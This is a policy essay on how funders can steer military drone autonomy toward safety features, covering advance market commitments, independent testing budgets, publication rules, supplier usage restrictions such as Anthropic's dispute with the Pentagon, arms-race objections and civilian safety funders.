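The best-known trial of an advance market commitment was for vaccines. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that then killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies have since developed three vaccines, health workers have immunized more than 150 million children, and the program has saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

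The three economists helped design the program, and they admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

The arithmetic for a drone feature is simple. Suppose, as an illustration, that a firm must spend $6 million to develop a stop command that works under jamming. It has a 40 percent chance of passing the test and would earn $500 on each drone sold. It breaks even when its expected earnings equal its costs:

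0.4 × $500 × *Q* = $6,000,000

So *Q* is 30,000. Unless the firm expects to sell at least that many drones if it passes, it does better to spend the money on something else. The funder can change every number in the equation.

| What the funder does | Chance that the firm passes and gets paid | Earnings per drone | Development cost the firm bears | Order needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | $500 | $6 million | 30,000 |
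| Lets firms rehearse the test | 60% | $500 | $6 million | 20,000 |
| Raises the price by $300 | 40% | $800 | $6 million | 18,750 |
| Pays half the development cost | 40% | $500 | $3 million | 15,000 |
| Does all three | 60% | $800 | $3 million | 6,250 |
| Makes a promise that firms only half believe | 20% | $500 | $6 million | 60,000 |

In the starting case, the funder pays the firm an extra $15 million if the feature works and nothing if it fails, which averages $6 million. If the funder instead pays half the development cost, it spends $3 million for certain and another $7.5 million if the feature works, which also averages $6 million. This grant cuts the firm's loss if the feature fails from $6 million to $3 million. A large contractor can take a 60 percent chance of losing $6 million, but a loss that size could bankrupt a small one, so grants matter more for small firms.

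Whether firms believe a funder's promise to buy matters as much as the amount promised. After a year of stopgap budgets, a firm could easily see an even chance of Congress withholding the money, and it would then need an order twice as large as if the money were certain. A funder can reduce this doubt by setting the money aside before the contest starts.

The winner of the second Drone Dominance contest received an order for 8,000 drones. At $500 each, that is $4 million, so the firm in the example would lose money by developing the feature even if it were certain to win.

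The rule for choosing winners also matters. In a contest with many entrants and one winner, the firm's chance of winning might fall to 10 percent, and it would need an order of 120,000. *Drone Dominance Program Opens $32M Solicitation for Reusable Bomber Drones* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer contest in which the department commits to buying from any vendor that meets the benchmarks. Under that rule, a firm can still make a sale when a rival succeeds. But the department has only about $32 million for the first orders, so each firm's order shrinks as more firms pass.

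Kremer and colleagues warn that a commitment can go wrong in several ways. Firms lobby for a specification that includes their own product and excludes a rival's. Politicians prefer products that are nearly finished because they want a success while in office. But a commitment to a finished product mostly pays for production, and a funder who wants a new safety feature needs to fund research.

The original design also includes a safeguard that may work badly here. Poor countries pay part of the price, which keeps donors from paying for a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants. A military version would charge units part of the cost of the stop command, and they might well decline to pay because the feature mainly protects other people. For a feature like this, the funder should pay the full extra cost and judge demand some other way.

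### Testing money and publication

Independent testing makes the other tools credible, because a condition or a commitment is only as good as the person checking it. It takes more trials than most programs plan for. Suppose a funder wants 95 percent confidence that a drone ignores fewer than 1 in 100 stop orders. Testers would have to see it obey *n* orders in a row, where

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest such *n* is 299. Testing all 23 systems in the second Drone Dominance final to that standard would take 6,877 stop orders, almost four times the number of flights soldiers made there. The tests could take far fewer flights than that, because a stop test does not destroy the drone and testers can repeat it many times in one flight.

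Testing money is easy to cut when budgets tighten or officials are in a hurry. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (2025) that Congress's defense policy bill would roll back testing requirements for new weapons, and the Pentagon's independent testing office now faces a cut of two-thirds. A funder can protect the money by reserving a fixed share of each purchase for testers outside the program. Two percent of the $240 million drone order would be $4.8 million. The testers also need a place in the schedule, because the money is wasted if their results arrive after the contract is awarded.

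Publication rules determine who else can use the results of funded research. DARPA required finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems, which gave defenders outside the military usable tools. By contrast, Sandberg reports that US orders to keep patents secret reduced later inventions based on those patents, even after officials lifted the orders. Secrecy is therefore useful for slowing a dangerous technology but harmful when the technology is protective.

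A sensible rule would have teams publish their methods for stopping their systems, test procedures and failure counts, but withhold trained targeting software and the weaknesses of drones already in service. However, an enemy can learn from failure counts, and a program office can call an embarrassing result sensitive to avoid publishing it. A publication deadline that gives the company time to fix the fault first would limit both problems. The funder should be careful about claiming a veto over publication, since a university project can then lose its exemption from export controls.

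### When suppliers set the conditions

Sellers can also set conditions on how their systems are used. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. Anthropic's terms barred using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

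Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3, he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had made its own deal within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic.

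The two sides disagree about who should decide. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the military's rules could not rest with one private company. Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions. The courts have split, because the company is contesting two designations under different laws:

- In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She wrote that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and had no articulable reason to believe it would sabotage its model.
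- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in operations. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

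Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association whose members have a stake in the outcome, says contractors that restrict how customers use their products face more uncertainty (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

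Limits that suppliers set are a weak way to steer military autonomy because the buyer can go elsewhere. In 2018 Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to find targets with AI, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir quickly took over the contract, as Toh and Mullins (2026) recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. But a supplier has power while it is hard to replace. For example, Toh and Mullins cite reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from important systems.

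The buyer can also steer AI away from safer uses. Records that Biddle (2026) obtained for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* show that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

The purchasing method affects how much power the government and the company each have. When the government buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, it buys on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Other methods divide the rights differently. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls setting rules through these agreements "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but inadequate. A company that writes a restriction into its own contract is at a disadvantage, because a rival can win the work by leaving it out. Putting the restriction in a call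 for proposals or in law removes that disadvantage by binding every bidder.

### Relabeled projects and relocated work

If funders pay for safety, applicants will describe their projects as safe. A team working on target recognition can honestly claim that a drone which recognizes tanks better will hit fewer ambulances. The US National Science Foundation addressed this problem in a program on safe learning systems by ruling out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance.

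A military funder can borrow that rule and also check whether the team would still build the same thing if the word "safety" were deleted from the proposal. Nielsen recommends repeated evaluations by independent people with different views, because a project that looked protective at the start may not stay that way. These measures won't catch every case, but they make the "safety" label harder to get.

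Another objection is that other funders will pay for work that one funder rejects. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, which covered most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders kept supporting this work, some states paid for the research to keep it from moving abroad, and the field continues.

A refusal by the main buyer shifts more work than a refusal by one laboratory or supplier. The buyer can find another supplier, as the Pentagon did with Maven, but a supplier that loses its main buyer has fewer places to go, particularly if its product has no civilian use. Sandberg argues for spending over refusing, because one willing funder can start a protective project, while stopping a harmful one takes agreement among all possible funders. A funder with a limited budget should therefore usually pay for the stop command first, then decide which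 projects to turn away.

### Rival states and commercial money

The most influential objection in Washington is that rivals will build autonomous weapons anyway. People who make this argument usually cite China's military-civil fusion, a policy that Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in 2015. It aims to move technology, people and money between civilian companies, universities and the armed forces. Under this policy, the navigation technology in a Chinese company's delivery drone could be used in a weapon without a separate military program. Analysts disagree about how well the policy works in practice. American officials pursue a milder version by giving small-business awards to dual-use firms.

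The policy makes it harder for outsiders to know what China is building. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that rivalry depends partly on how easily a state can tell another's civilian technology from its military technology. When a state cannot tell them apart, caution pushes it to treat the other's civilian progress as a threat.

The concern that restricting research would help adversaries is a good argument against broad exclusions. If a US funder refused to support any research on drone perception, it would leave the field to others without making anyone safer. The concern is a poor argument against most safety features, because a drone that obeys its own commander does not help the enemy. Some features do reduce performance, such as breaking off an attack when the communications link fails, and the funder has to acknowledge that loss.

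An arms race does not rule out safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that the United States developed its methods for setting acceptable risk during the nuclear race with the Soviet Union, and argues that officials now cite a race with China as a reason to abandon them.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model when a state that is behind will use a risky technology before making it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it waits until it catches up. It is less likely to wait when the rivals are bitter and capable. So the strength of the objection depends on relations between the two countries, which research funders do not control.

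Funders can pay for research on how to check whether a rival is complying with an arms control agreement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for software, so an inspector could not tell which of two identical-looking drones picks its own targets. Research on verifying software would help any future agreement, and no company has much reason to pay for it.

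Commercial spending on AI far exceeds what a defense research office can offer. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that for every $400 spent each year on advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. A defense funder cannot slow general progress in AI, so it should not plan on doing so.

Military funding has much more influence over turning general software into a weapon than over developing the software itself. Companies will improve vision software without military money, but no civilian customer needs a drone that can abandon an attack. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people at AI firms and found that they considered the Defense Department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. The department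 can therefore ask more of these firms. Its requirements may also spread to civilian products, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) suggests.

### Whether military autonomy can be safer at all

Some critics reject the whole effort to steer autonomy towards safer uses. They argue that militaries will use a weapon more often if it is more reliable, and that even the rescue robot makes it easier to fight a battle with heavy casualties. They would say the stop command helps sell the weapon. By contrast, an analysis in Lawfare raises the possibility that autonomous weapons could reduce both civilian and military casualties.

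The disagreement is largely about what the force would have done without the drone. Range tests cannot answer that, and the answer will differ from war to war. Before paying, a funder can at least write down what it expects the drone to replace, so that others can later check whether forces used the drone instead of something worse or in addition to it.

I think the critics are right about projects where the funder's only evidence of safety is greater accuracy. They are less convincing about mine clearance, where a successful machine removes a danger that would otherwise outlast the war. Those who still object could consistently work on arms control and civilian research instead.

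### Civilian funders

Civilian agencies can pay for safety research without justifying it as a military advantage. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI predictable and under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports total funding of more than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, and 60 projects in eight countries. Company money pays for more research, but the institute also evaluates those companies' models, so it needs to keep donors out of project selection.

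Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted DARPA's model of powerful program managers but does not serve a military customer. It committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program that set out to produce mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave in critical settings. The program resembles DARPA's Assured Autonomy, but ARIA's managers do not need to promise that the results will help field weapons faster.

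The National Science Foundation leaves more decisions to researchers. Its program on safe learning systems opened in 2023 with $20 million from the foundation and philanthropic partners, and was small compared with DARPA's safety programs. FAS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends that the foundation and the White House science office make such research a priority.

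All three publish more freely than a defense agency, and a protective method that anyone can inspect is easier to trust. They can also work on questions that do not interest a military, such as how a machine should treat bystanders. Their weakness is that a civilian agency does not buy drones, so it cannot make a stop command a condition of entry or promise to order 30,000 of them. Its method reaches an armed drone only if a military buyer asks for it.
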